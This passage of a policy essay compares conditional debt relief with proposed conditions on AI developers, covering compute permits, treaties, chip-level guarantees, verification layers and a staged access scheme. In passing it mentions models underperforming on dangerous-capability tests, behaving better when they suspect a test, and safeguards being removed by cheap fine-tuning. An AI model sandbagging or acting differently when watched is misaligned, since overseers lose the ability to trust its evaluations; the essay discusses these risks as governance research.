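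Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 needs 80 permits, while one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150. If a permit costs $1 million, the second developer pays $70 million more. It would save money by matching the first developer's safeguards if that cost less than $70 million.

This arrangement rewards partial improvement, unlike a pass-or-fail condition. It also applies to every new training run, so a developer has a continuing reason to keep its safeguards. But a rich developer could pay the extra $70 million and train a dangerous model anyway. Christoph sees permits as one of several layers, alongside evaluations and incident reporting.

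Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme. If auditors examined one run in ten, the fine would have to exceed $700 million to deter a developer that could save $70 million by cheating. Regulators might hesitate to impose a fine that large, just as lenders hesitate to stop a loan.

Christoph bases the scheme on the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. Compute is harder to price than carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the same amount of compute can train a weather model or a model that helps people build weapons. The risk multiplier is supposed to correct for this, so the scheme depends on evaluators setting it accurately.

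### A treaty that can pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends its own treaty, which would cover any model trained with more than a set number of operations. The proposals it reviews set that threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. One H100 GPU running at full speed would perform 10²¹ operations in about 12 days, and 10²⁵ would take 10,000 of them the same time.

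Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would have access to the inner workings of each model above the threshold and would test it at intervals during its development. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to ensure that the developer paused work on it.

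As in debt relief, officials would review progress and decide whether the next stage could begin. But a developer that passed would receive only permission to continue. The rewards would go to countries, and Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives. In one version, member countries would restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet the standards.

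The treaty's main weakness is that each government would have to stop its own developers. A lender loses little by withholding money from Zambia, but a government that paused its leading AI company would be helping foreign rivals. Safety institutes may also be able to test only models developed in their own countries, so China would have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both countries to take part to be effective.

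### Access in return for inspection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries a clearer reward. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Gomes cites Klein and Patrick, who examined this bargain as a model for AI, and Robinson, who proposed that the United States and China negotiate an agency like the IAEA for AI by 2028.

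In Gomes's version, penalties increase in steps. A country or company that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. If it kept breaking them, it would lose its certification. After serious or repeated breaches, the agency would refer the case to member countries, which could stop exporting chips to it and bar it from shared computing facilities. Small first penalties are more credible than a threat to end all access at once. But the agency could not impose the final penalties itself, much as the IMF could not force other creditors to cancel debts.

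AI inspectors also couldn't detect theft by checking for missing stock, as nuclear inspectors can with uranium, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Gomes accepts this difference and would therefore monitor the chips.

Whether rivals would keep such an agreement depends partly on how fast they could catch a cheat. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, use a simple model in which the agreement holds under three conditions:

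- A country that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race for dominance.
- Countries put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more.
- They do not consider winning much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation shows why these figures are plausible. Suppose the balance of power is worth 100 points, winning is worth 150, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing. With a 75% chance of winning, a cheat can expect 0.75 × 0.9 × 150, or about 101 points, so it gains almost nothing by cheating. If slow detection raised that chance to 95%, it could expect 128 points and would probably cheat.

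### A chip that checks the rules

All these proposals depend on someone knowing how developers use their chips. Petrie and colleagues propose a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which would let the hardware provide much of that information. It would work as follows:

1. **A tamper-proof enclosure** surrounds the AI chip and its memory. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys, including the one it uses to sign reports. The designers could also have it destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
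2. **A second processor**, the guarantee processor, sits inside the enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. It keeps signed receipts for the chip's work and can combine them with receipts from other chips. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a model, the processors can certify that training took fewer than 10 units without revealing anything else.
3. **A set of rules** tells the processor what to allow. It might block any training run above a certain size, or require a test before training continues. The chip's owner, a government or a group of governments could control the rules. Alternatively, the processor could report on the chip's work without blocking anything.
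4. **An operating licence** lets the chip run for a limited time. When the licence expires, the chip either stops or falls back on a basic set of rules that still allows small or known-safe tasks.

The expiry date matters because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. An owner could block a shutdown command but could not forge a renewal, so the authority can withdraw access by not renewing the licence, even if the chip is in a hostile country. This would remove one of the main differences between selling chips and renting them out. It would also let an authority supply compute in instalments, for example by giving a developer three months of use and reviewing its safety practices before renewing the licence.

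A licence could also expire after the chip has done a set amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter that counts the chip's clock cycles, the ticks that pace its operations. Each licence would carry a serial number and name a single chip, so the owner could not reuse or share it. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors.

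Whoever issues the licences could misuse them. A government could disable the chips of a political opponent or of a foreign company that competes with domestic ones. Gomes cites Heim's warning that even allies might refuse to buy chips that another country could switch off. Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any penalty, letting independent auditors inspect a permanent log of decisions, and having the rules lapse unless governments renew them.

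When governments share control of the chips, requiring all of them to sign a renewal would let any one of them disable the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, a developer needs only one lenient government to renew. Requiring a majority would be a sensible compromise, and the basic rules would limit the harm from a wrongful refusal.

### Checking from outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Ideally, each could detect a violation even if the others failed.

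| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip records its own work | The most detailed evidence | Owners or suppliers may have tampered with the chip |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Some versions fit existing chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| Outside sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs | They fit existing chips | Imprecise |
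| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations, with protection and perhaps rewards | Simple and almost ready to use | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple | Staff may lie |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Needs no cooperation | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

Each layer has to establish whether developers have described their work truthfully, whether that work follows the rules, whether known data centres are also doing undeclared work, and whether there are secret data centres. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest check, so perfect records from every registered chip are of little use if a country has a large unregistered data centre.

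Outside measurement can compare a data centre's declared work with its capacity. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its declared work accounts for 6.5 million, the other 700,000 are enough to keep about 970 chips busy all month. Power meters can help show whether those chips were idle. But with a 5% measurement error, the owner could still hide the work of 500 chips. Baker and colleagues accept this kind of error because they aim to detect projects that use thousands of chips for months.

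Large projects also involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 712 for Gemini. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With ten people, it would be about 10%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but a small, carefully chosen team is clearly harder to catch. Whistleblowing will become less reliable as AI does more of the work and fewer employees know what is happening.

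Inspectors can visit suspicious buildings, check that chips are where the owner says they are, and look for signs of tampering. They first need to know where to look, and satellite images and customs records can help. Scholefield and colleagues rate customs and financial records as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, and finally methods built into chips.

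### What these methods can and cannot show

Chips could give fairly good evidence of their location. O'Gara and colleagues describe a method in which a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers usually narrow the location to one country, but they do not show who is using the chip over the internet.

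Secure chips could also show how much computation went into a model, and certify that a particular model produced a particular answer. They could run a test without revealing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology.

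Checks built into chips cannot yet show that a model is safe. One reason is that they cannot detect what people intend to do with the results of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which involves the same computation whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. Many safety properties are also too vague for a chip to check automatically.

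Tests would still be weak even with better hardware. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can significantly change a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They quote the UK institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". A developer might also train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Even when the developer is honest, results can be hard to interpret, since a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon.

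A model can also change after the test. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who weakened a model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples for less than $0.20. Secure chips could help by running only the version that passed. That protection works only while the weights stay on those chips, so it would not cover a model that anyone can download.

An authority could make compute depend on whether a developer had run an agreed test, kept its weights on approved chips or stayed below a size limit. Neither chips nor inspections can yet be used to check reliably whether the model itself is safe. Conditions on developers' actions are still worth having, but Mozambique's experience suggests that developers may become very good at producing the required evidence without reducing the danger much.

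### How ready the technology is

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that engineers could build some version of their device. They expected the work to take several years and thought early versions would be less secure or could enforce only simple rules. Early versions would also need occasional physical inspections, because they thought the original idea of a flawless chip that enforced the rules itself and never had to report to anyone was probably not feasible, at least at first.

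Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, reached a similar view in July 2025. They found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but warned that anyone cheating could probably get round the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews needed much less preparation.

Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated chip protections built by leading companies, although some products have improved. Hardware companies rarely ask the best outside experts to attack their designs, and stronger security can make a chip slower or delay its release. Ordinary security mostly protects a chip's owner from outsiders. Verification is harder because the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and perhaps a government's help.

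Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, they found $4.1 million in grants for research on flexible guarantees in 2024 and expected between $2 million and $10 million more for related work in 2025. Because the research has received so little money, its slow progress is weak evidence that the technology cannot work.

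Chips without the new features will also stay in use for years. Gomes replies that governments can start with new production, as they did when they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This is reasonable in the long run, because AI chips become outdated quickly and developers want the newest ones. It helps less against a developer that already has enough older chips to train a dangerous model.

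If monitoring became reliable enough, governments might sell chips to countries they now refuse. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls, and would probably still want other safeguards. If a government sold a million chips because it trusted their built-in reports, and then discovered a flaw, it could lose its ability to monitor or disable any of them. Renting out compute is safer until the hardware has withstood serious attacks.

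## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In all six of the cases below, someone withheld a benefit until the recipient did something. They have little else in common.

| Case | Benefit withheld | Requirement | Who checked | After a missed condition | What the giver could take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPC debt relief | Cancellation of debts | Triggers, a poverty strategy and an IMF programme on track | IMF and World Bank staff, largely using governments' figures | A delay or a waiver | Nothing after the completion point |
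| Water in Dar es Salaam | Debt relief, then new loans | A private operator | World Bank | A waiver for the debt relief, but not for the repair loans | Only loan instalments not yet paid |
| Wages in Zambia | IMF loans, and through them debt relief | Public wages within 8% of national income | IMF staff | Zambia lost its IMF programme, and debt relief came late | Only loan instalments not yet paid |
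| US chip licences | Advanced AI chips | Checks on customers and users, and protection of American supply | Sellers, a US laboratory and the Commerce Department | Refusal or blacklisting | Future chips and spare parts |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Access to the market | A repaired safeguard | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | The model stayed offline for 19 days | Market access, at any time |
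| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | General release | More testing, and a short list of early customers | CAISI | Unknown, because OpenAI complied | Market access, at any time |

The usual penalty was a wait, and even the blacklisting of Megaspeed came long after the first suspicions.

### Threats that hurt the enforcer

A government that withholds chips or market access may set back companies it counts on to stay ahead of China. Developers therefore have the same reason as borrowers to doubt that a severe threat will be carried out.

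In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days, so it is clearly willing to act against a leading developer. But that is a short time, and the government wanted a specific repair, so the episode is weak evidence that it would keep such a company out of the market for a year. Debt relief creditors were also much more willing to delay relief than to refuse it, and anyone designing conditions for AI developers should probably expect the same of governments.

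A threat is hardest to believe when a company makes it against itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". No outsider could have enforced the pause, and Anthropic would have lost business while its rivals carried on.

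However, Anthropic did stop briefly nine months later, though no rule required it to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. A company may be willing to make a short stop that it would not promise in advance, but outsiders cannot plan around a stop that depends on the company's own judgement.

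### Whether developers want the reforms

Conditions on governments worked best when the government already wanted the reform. One way to judge how much AI developers want reform is to look at their own safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Twelve developers have published one, and most began before any law required it.

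There is some evidence of real commitment. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to build better classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It had hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function", because staff would have to treat safeguards as launch requirements. A loan condition can do the same for a finance minister facing a reluctant parliament. Anthropic also aimed to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. This is modest evidence because Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, but it had called the goal a research problem and had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it.

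The frameworks' later history is less encouraging. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions at seven companies. Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of AI research from its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

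These figures leave out 173 commitments that the companies added. With those included, slightly under half of all the changes were weakenings. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The exact percentages are uncertain because Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) independently reports that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some commitments without clear justification.

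Anthropic explained its own retreat at length, saying that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous and that one company could not meet the highest levels of protection alone. It cited as an example a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting weights "currently not possible". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up hard commitments, but prefers an open break now to a silent one later. Yet Anthropic was only partly open about even this revision. By Zhu's count, it made 86 material changes and did not clearly identify 58 of them in its account.

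A sceptic will notice that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as its models approached the levels that might have required a pause. Poor countries' governments also found it easier to promise reforms than to carry them out. Anthropic's explanation could be sincere and the sceptic could still be right about the timing, because a company learns how hard a promise is to keep only when it has to act on it.

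### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, protect their weights and report publicly on safety. The government offered no reward and created no way to monitor compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them.

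| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average of the seven companies that signed first | 69% |
| Average of the eight that signed next | 45% |
| Average for protecting weights | 17% |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. This pattern is consistent with the idea of ownership, since companies did most where they had their own reasons to act. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first companies to sign scored higher because their practices already fitted the commitments. Lenders similarly get good results when they pick borrowers that are already willing to reform.

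The low score for protecting weights probably exaggerates the problem. A company scored zero if it published no evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures private. Some of them also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. The study is better evidence that outsiders could not tell which companies had kept their commitments.

Competition makes ownership work differently for developers. Mozambique could reform its schools without losing anything to Zambia, whereas a developer that delays a model for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule and still refuse to follow it alone. Conditions that bind every leading developer might succeed where a company's own promise failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside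 evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of development. But a company that asks for regulation may prefer rules it already meets.

### Other suppliers

Only a creditor can cancel the debt it is owed, so a country in the HIPC Initiative could not get debt relief elsewhere. It could look elsewhere for new loans, though, and Chinese lending weakened the World Bank's bargaining position. Access to compute is more like new loans than debt relief, because a developer that dislikes one supplier's conditions can look for another supplier, smuggle chips, or rent them abroad.

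In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said rivalled leading American systems, although export controls had severely limited the chips it could buy. Gomes takes this as evidence that controls alone cannot keep capable models from appearing. He also cites figures showing that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

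These facts weaken conditions on use much more than conditions on training. A government that withheld advanced chips could still slow a developer's next model considerably, but it could not keep last year's abilities scarce for long, because models with those abilities soon run on cheaper equipment that nobody monitors. Conditions on compute are therefore most useful for frontier models, and trying to extend them to ordinary models will mostly push people towards other suppliers.

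### Conditions that multiply

Conditions on AI tend to accumulate, as Tanzania's did, even when a company writes them for itself. Zhu traced 49 commitments in one version of Meta's framework and found that Meta added 57 in the next.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, most of them from American states. They share four basic duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. But New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California and the EU's code of practice vary the deadline with the incident's severity. Illinois requires outside evaluation, whereas California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used it. A developer that operates in all these places needs several procedures for the same incident or test.

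Legislators have removed conditions as well. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the newer state bills omit that requirement. Large developers can also handle the extra paperwork, which Tanzania's few senior officials could not. Conditions on AI will probably multiply, but they are more likely to keep smaller companies out than to overwhelm the leading ones.

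### Permission can harm outsiders

Debt relief lifts a burden. Creditors who cancelled the debts of a country that had not met the conditions lost money, but the country's people were unlikely to be worse off. Compute and permission to release a model, by contrast, let a developer do something that may hurt people who had no part in the agreement.

The giver's mistakes therefore have different costs. Suppose a month's wait costs a developer and its customers $500 million, and a certain kind of misuse would cause $50 billion of damage. The wait is worthwhile if a month of testing lowers the chance of that misuse by more than one percentage point. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, but a small risk can justify a delay that would look absurd for a loan.

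Waivers also need more care in AI than in debt relief. The IMF could safely excuse Sri Lanka's small missed payment, but a government that excuses a developer from a safety test passes the risk on to the public. It could excuse a late report or waive a formality, but it should rarely waive a test that bears directly on serious harm.

Refusing permission can also hurt outsiders, such as a hospital that needs a new model to defend its computers. But a wrongful delay usually ends when whoever refused permission corrects the mistake, while some of the harm from a dangerous model would be permanent.

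### Rich developers and poor debtors

The debt relief promised to Chad was worth $170 million. A frontier AI system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), and only five to ten American companies make one. Governments want these companies to succeed and compete to attract their data centres.

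Developers can therefore influence the conditions far more than a poor country could. New York legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation from their bill after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California legislators added the same requirement to theirs in July 2025 and later removed it. CSIS finds that the bills with the heaviest requirements failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Legislators may simply have learned from the companies what was practical, but poor countries seldom had the chance to inform the IMF in the same way.

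Their position also affects what outside evaluators can tell the public. In autumn 2026, METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published account, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a fair reason. METR saw the evidence and could still reach its own conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust. A regulator that ties access to computing power to such an assessment would need to see all the evidence and decide for itself what to publish.

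A rich company can pay fines and repair its safeguards quickly, so if it misses a condition, it is more likely to have chosen to. This gives a government an advantage that the IMF lacked, since the IMF often had to ask whether a borrowing government was unwilling or merely unable to comply.

### When to bargain and when to use the law

The IMF cannot order Zambia to do anything, so it has to offer something. If Congress passes a law, the US government can order an American company to test its models without offering anything in return. For domestic developers, the closer comparison is with licensing, in which the law forbids an activity unless a company meets certain standards, as it already does for banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly, American law often regulates the company rather than each product.

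Bargaining fits foreign governments and companies much better. Congress can't inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi without the United Arab Emirates' consent, but the United States can refuse to supply it with chips. Like a debtor government, the buyer is outside the supplier's authority, wants something valuable and can refuse the terms. The comparison with debt relief is therefore most useful for chip exports and least useful for American developers' models.

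An advocate of bargaining at home could reply that Congress has not passed a licensing law, and that waiting for one leaves the public unprotected. This is a good argument for voluntary agreements in the meantime. They can also lead to legislation. GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. But a voluntary agreement does not bind a developer that refuses to sign, and that developer may be the one that most needs supervision.

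### What a government can take back

Debt cancellation was permanent, so creditors lost leverage over a country once they had granted relief. Governments can largely avoid this problem with AI developers because they can withdraw a licence whenever the law allows, so conditions can continue for as long as the developer operates.

But debt relief was valuable partly because it was permanent. A country that finished the scheme knew that its creditors could not reverse the relief. A developer that might lose its licence after the next election has less reason to spend heavily on qualifying for it, as the fate of the Diffusion Rule suggests. A government could reduce this problem by granting fixed-term licences and publishing the grounds for ending them early.

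Publishing a model's weights reverses the position, because nobody can recall them. Free software lets people run smaller models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, many of them altered versions of earlier ones. Publishing the weights of a frontier model is thus a kind of completion point, at which all leverage over that model ends, so any test that matters has to come first. A developer that keeps its weights private can start with a limited release and correct mistakes as it goes.

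### Measuring safety

AI safety has no measure comparable to inflation. Statisticians can disagree about how to measure inflation, but they have a common method, so if a loan requires inflation below 10% and prices rise by 30%, nobody will seriously argue that the government met the target.

Anthropic's experience with biological risks shows the difficulty. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick, easy tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

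A revision can also remove the number from a condition. Google DeepMind's threshold once referred to a doubling in the pace of research, and an outsider with the right data could have checked whether the company had crossed it. The newer wording, "substantially accelerating", leaves much more to the company's judgement. If a regulator uses such wording, it gains the same discretion, and developers will reasonably worry that it will favour its friends.

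Debt relief had vague conditions too. The Boards judged Mozambique on "satisfactory progress", and there is no agreed measure of good governance. Lenders responded by choosing things they could count, and AI regulators can do the same. CAISI could check that Anthropic had repaired a known weakness, even though it could not have given Fable 5 an overall safety score. Such narrow tests are useful as long as officials don't treat passing them as proof of overall safety.

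### A year is a long time in AI

Under the debt relief scheme, a country had to carry out its poverty strategy for at least a year. Models change much more in a year than governments usually do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. In November 2026 these researchers, who work at METR, reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over any period,

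growth in task length = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

Task length would double 3.3 times in a year, growing about tenfold. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A year later they would complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

| Period | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| US review before release | Up to 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Sudan's track record | At least 6 months | 3 times |
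| Carrying out a poverty strategy | At least 1 year | 10 times |
| Wait before most of the proposed SAFE AI Act applies | 18 months | 32 times |
| First track record for debt relief | Normally 3 years | About 1,000 times |

The longest projections should not be taken literally, because a trend this steep may not last three years. The one-year figure is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error would put a year's growth between eightfold and thirteenfold. The task lengths are less certain than the doubling time.

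A tenfold rise in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so another tenfold rise would probably be a substantial improvement.

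*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a more serious challenge, arguing that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in real work. One projection puts the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time at almost 27 hours, but data from inside OpenAI suggest about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected.

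Naam's figures are probably the better guide to how soon AI will replace a researcher, because real work is messy and mistakes can have serious consequences. They are less reassuring about hacking, where the attacker can often see at once whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. Even if task length took twice as long to double, it would still roughly triple in a year, so a year-old safety test would remain a poor guide to the current model.

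Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest avoiding the problem by regulating the company and its procedures instead of the individual model. A record of honest reporting and prompt repairs is still evidence about a developer after it has replaced all its original models. Debt relief worked like this too, since the record belonged to the government and not to any one budget. But procedures that were adequate for a weak model may not be for a strong one, so a good record can reduce the need for new tests but not replace them.

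Frameworks also change quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. A rule requiring a developer to follow its own policy for a year would have to specify which version counts. Otherwise, the developer could comply by lowering its standards.

### Who would pay for bad conditions

Finance ministers negotiated the terms of debt relief, but when it went wrong, pupils ended up in larger classes. Badly designed conditions on AI would also harm people who had no say in them.

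Slow or arbitrary reviews would keep useful tools from users, and firms with early access would gain an advantage over their competitors. Weak conditions could be worse for users, because people may trust a model more when they hear that the government has checked it. If the government checked only for hacking risks, that trust would be misplaced for all other risks.

Fixed costs would burden small developers most. A $2 million audit takes 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% at one that earns $10 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules only to companies whose spending on AI research or compute exceeds a high threshold, which would spare nearly all small companies. The threshold would become less reliable if someone found a way to develop dangerous abilities cheaply. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model already outperformed many larger ones at mathematics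 and coding.

Poorer countries have the fewest alternatives. Gomes cites research that found large public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 of the cloud regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Conditions that discouraged companies from publishing model weights would leave many other countries able to use AI only over the internet, with their data passing through foreign computers and on terms that a foreign company or government could change.

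Poorer countries could also suffer badly from a dangerous model, since many have little money for computer security, so they would not necessarily be better off without any conditions. They have an interest in careful rules about which model weights are too dangerous to publish. But American agencies and companies would make most of those decisions, and they don't need to consult a health ministry in Malawi, just as Tanzania's lenders didn't need to consult households in Dar es Salaam.

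## A staged scheme for one AI developer, worked through

Suppose Congress has passed a law requiring developers to get permission before offering a frontier model to the public. A fictional company, Alder, has trained such a model and wants to sell access to it over the internet while keeping the weights on its own computers. The scheme below is an illustration. Some of its figures follow real practice in drug approval and AI testing, and the rest are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

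The scheme limits how many people can use the model. For a foreign developer, a government could limit compute in the same stages, and chips with expiring licences could one day enforce the limit.

### The stages

| Stage | What Alder must do | What it may do | How long the stage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Complete three prior actions | Nothing yet | Until Alder finishes |
| Interim access | Check its users' identities and prepare for four tests | Serve up to 1 million users | Six months, plus two if Alder is repairing a fault |
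| Full access | Pass the four tests | Serve anyone | Six months |
| Renewal | Pass the tests again with its current model | Serve anyone | Another six months |

**Entry.** Alder first gives an outside evaluator four weeks to test the model for dangerous abilities. It also shows inspectors how it protects the weights and opens its records to the evaluator for a longer audit, which must start before the model has any users. Data on American cancer drugs offer some support for starting early. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that drugs sold on early evidence took an average of three years to win full approval if the follow-up trial was already running, and 4.9 years if it started later. But companies may start trials sooner for their most promising drugs, so the early start may not explain the whole difference.

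Prior actions come from IMF lending. The debt relief scheme also required a track record, normally of three years. That would be far too long for AI, so Alder needs none. The drawback is that a developer with a bad history can enter as easily as one with a good one. Four weeks of testing will not make up for that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an audit this short, the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment.

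**Interim access** copies interim debt relief, but with a smaller share of the reward. Chad received 60% of the IMF's relief early and then had little reason to hurry. Alder's interim access is worth $20 million a month, a fifth of the $100 million from full access. The limit on users works well against harms that grow with the number of users, but much less well against a skilled hacker, who needs only one account, so Alder has to know who its interim users are.

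**Full access.** Alder gets full access as soon as it passes four tests, much as countries reached the floating completion point by finishing their reforms:

1. The evaluator repeats a sample of Alder's own safety tests and gets similar results.
2. Alder's safeguards block at least 99% of attempts to use known jailbreaks. When the evaluator attacks repeatedly from ten secret accounts, Alder closes at least nine within a day.
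3. Hired hackers fail to copy a dummy file that Alder protects in the same way as the weights.
4. The evaluator stages ten safety incidents, and Alder reports all of them within 72 hours.

Tanzania's proposed triggers contained 28 actions, and most of Mozambique's conditions required documents. Alder's list is shorter, and a well-written plan would not meet any of its conditions. Staging incidents also avoids penalizing Alder for honest reporting, because the evaluator knows how many reports to expect. But Alder might behave better whenever it suspects a test, and a dangerous model could pass all four conditions.

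**Expiry.** Full debt relief was irrevocable, but Alder's access ends after six months unless the authority renews it. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in that time. The licence also stops covering the model if Alder changes it substantially. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. Deciding which changes are substantial will be difficult because developers adjust their models constantly. If the authority is late with a renewal, Alder keeps its access for 30 more days.

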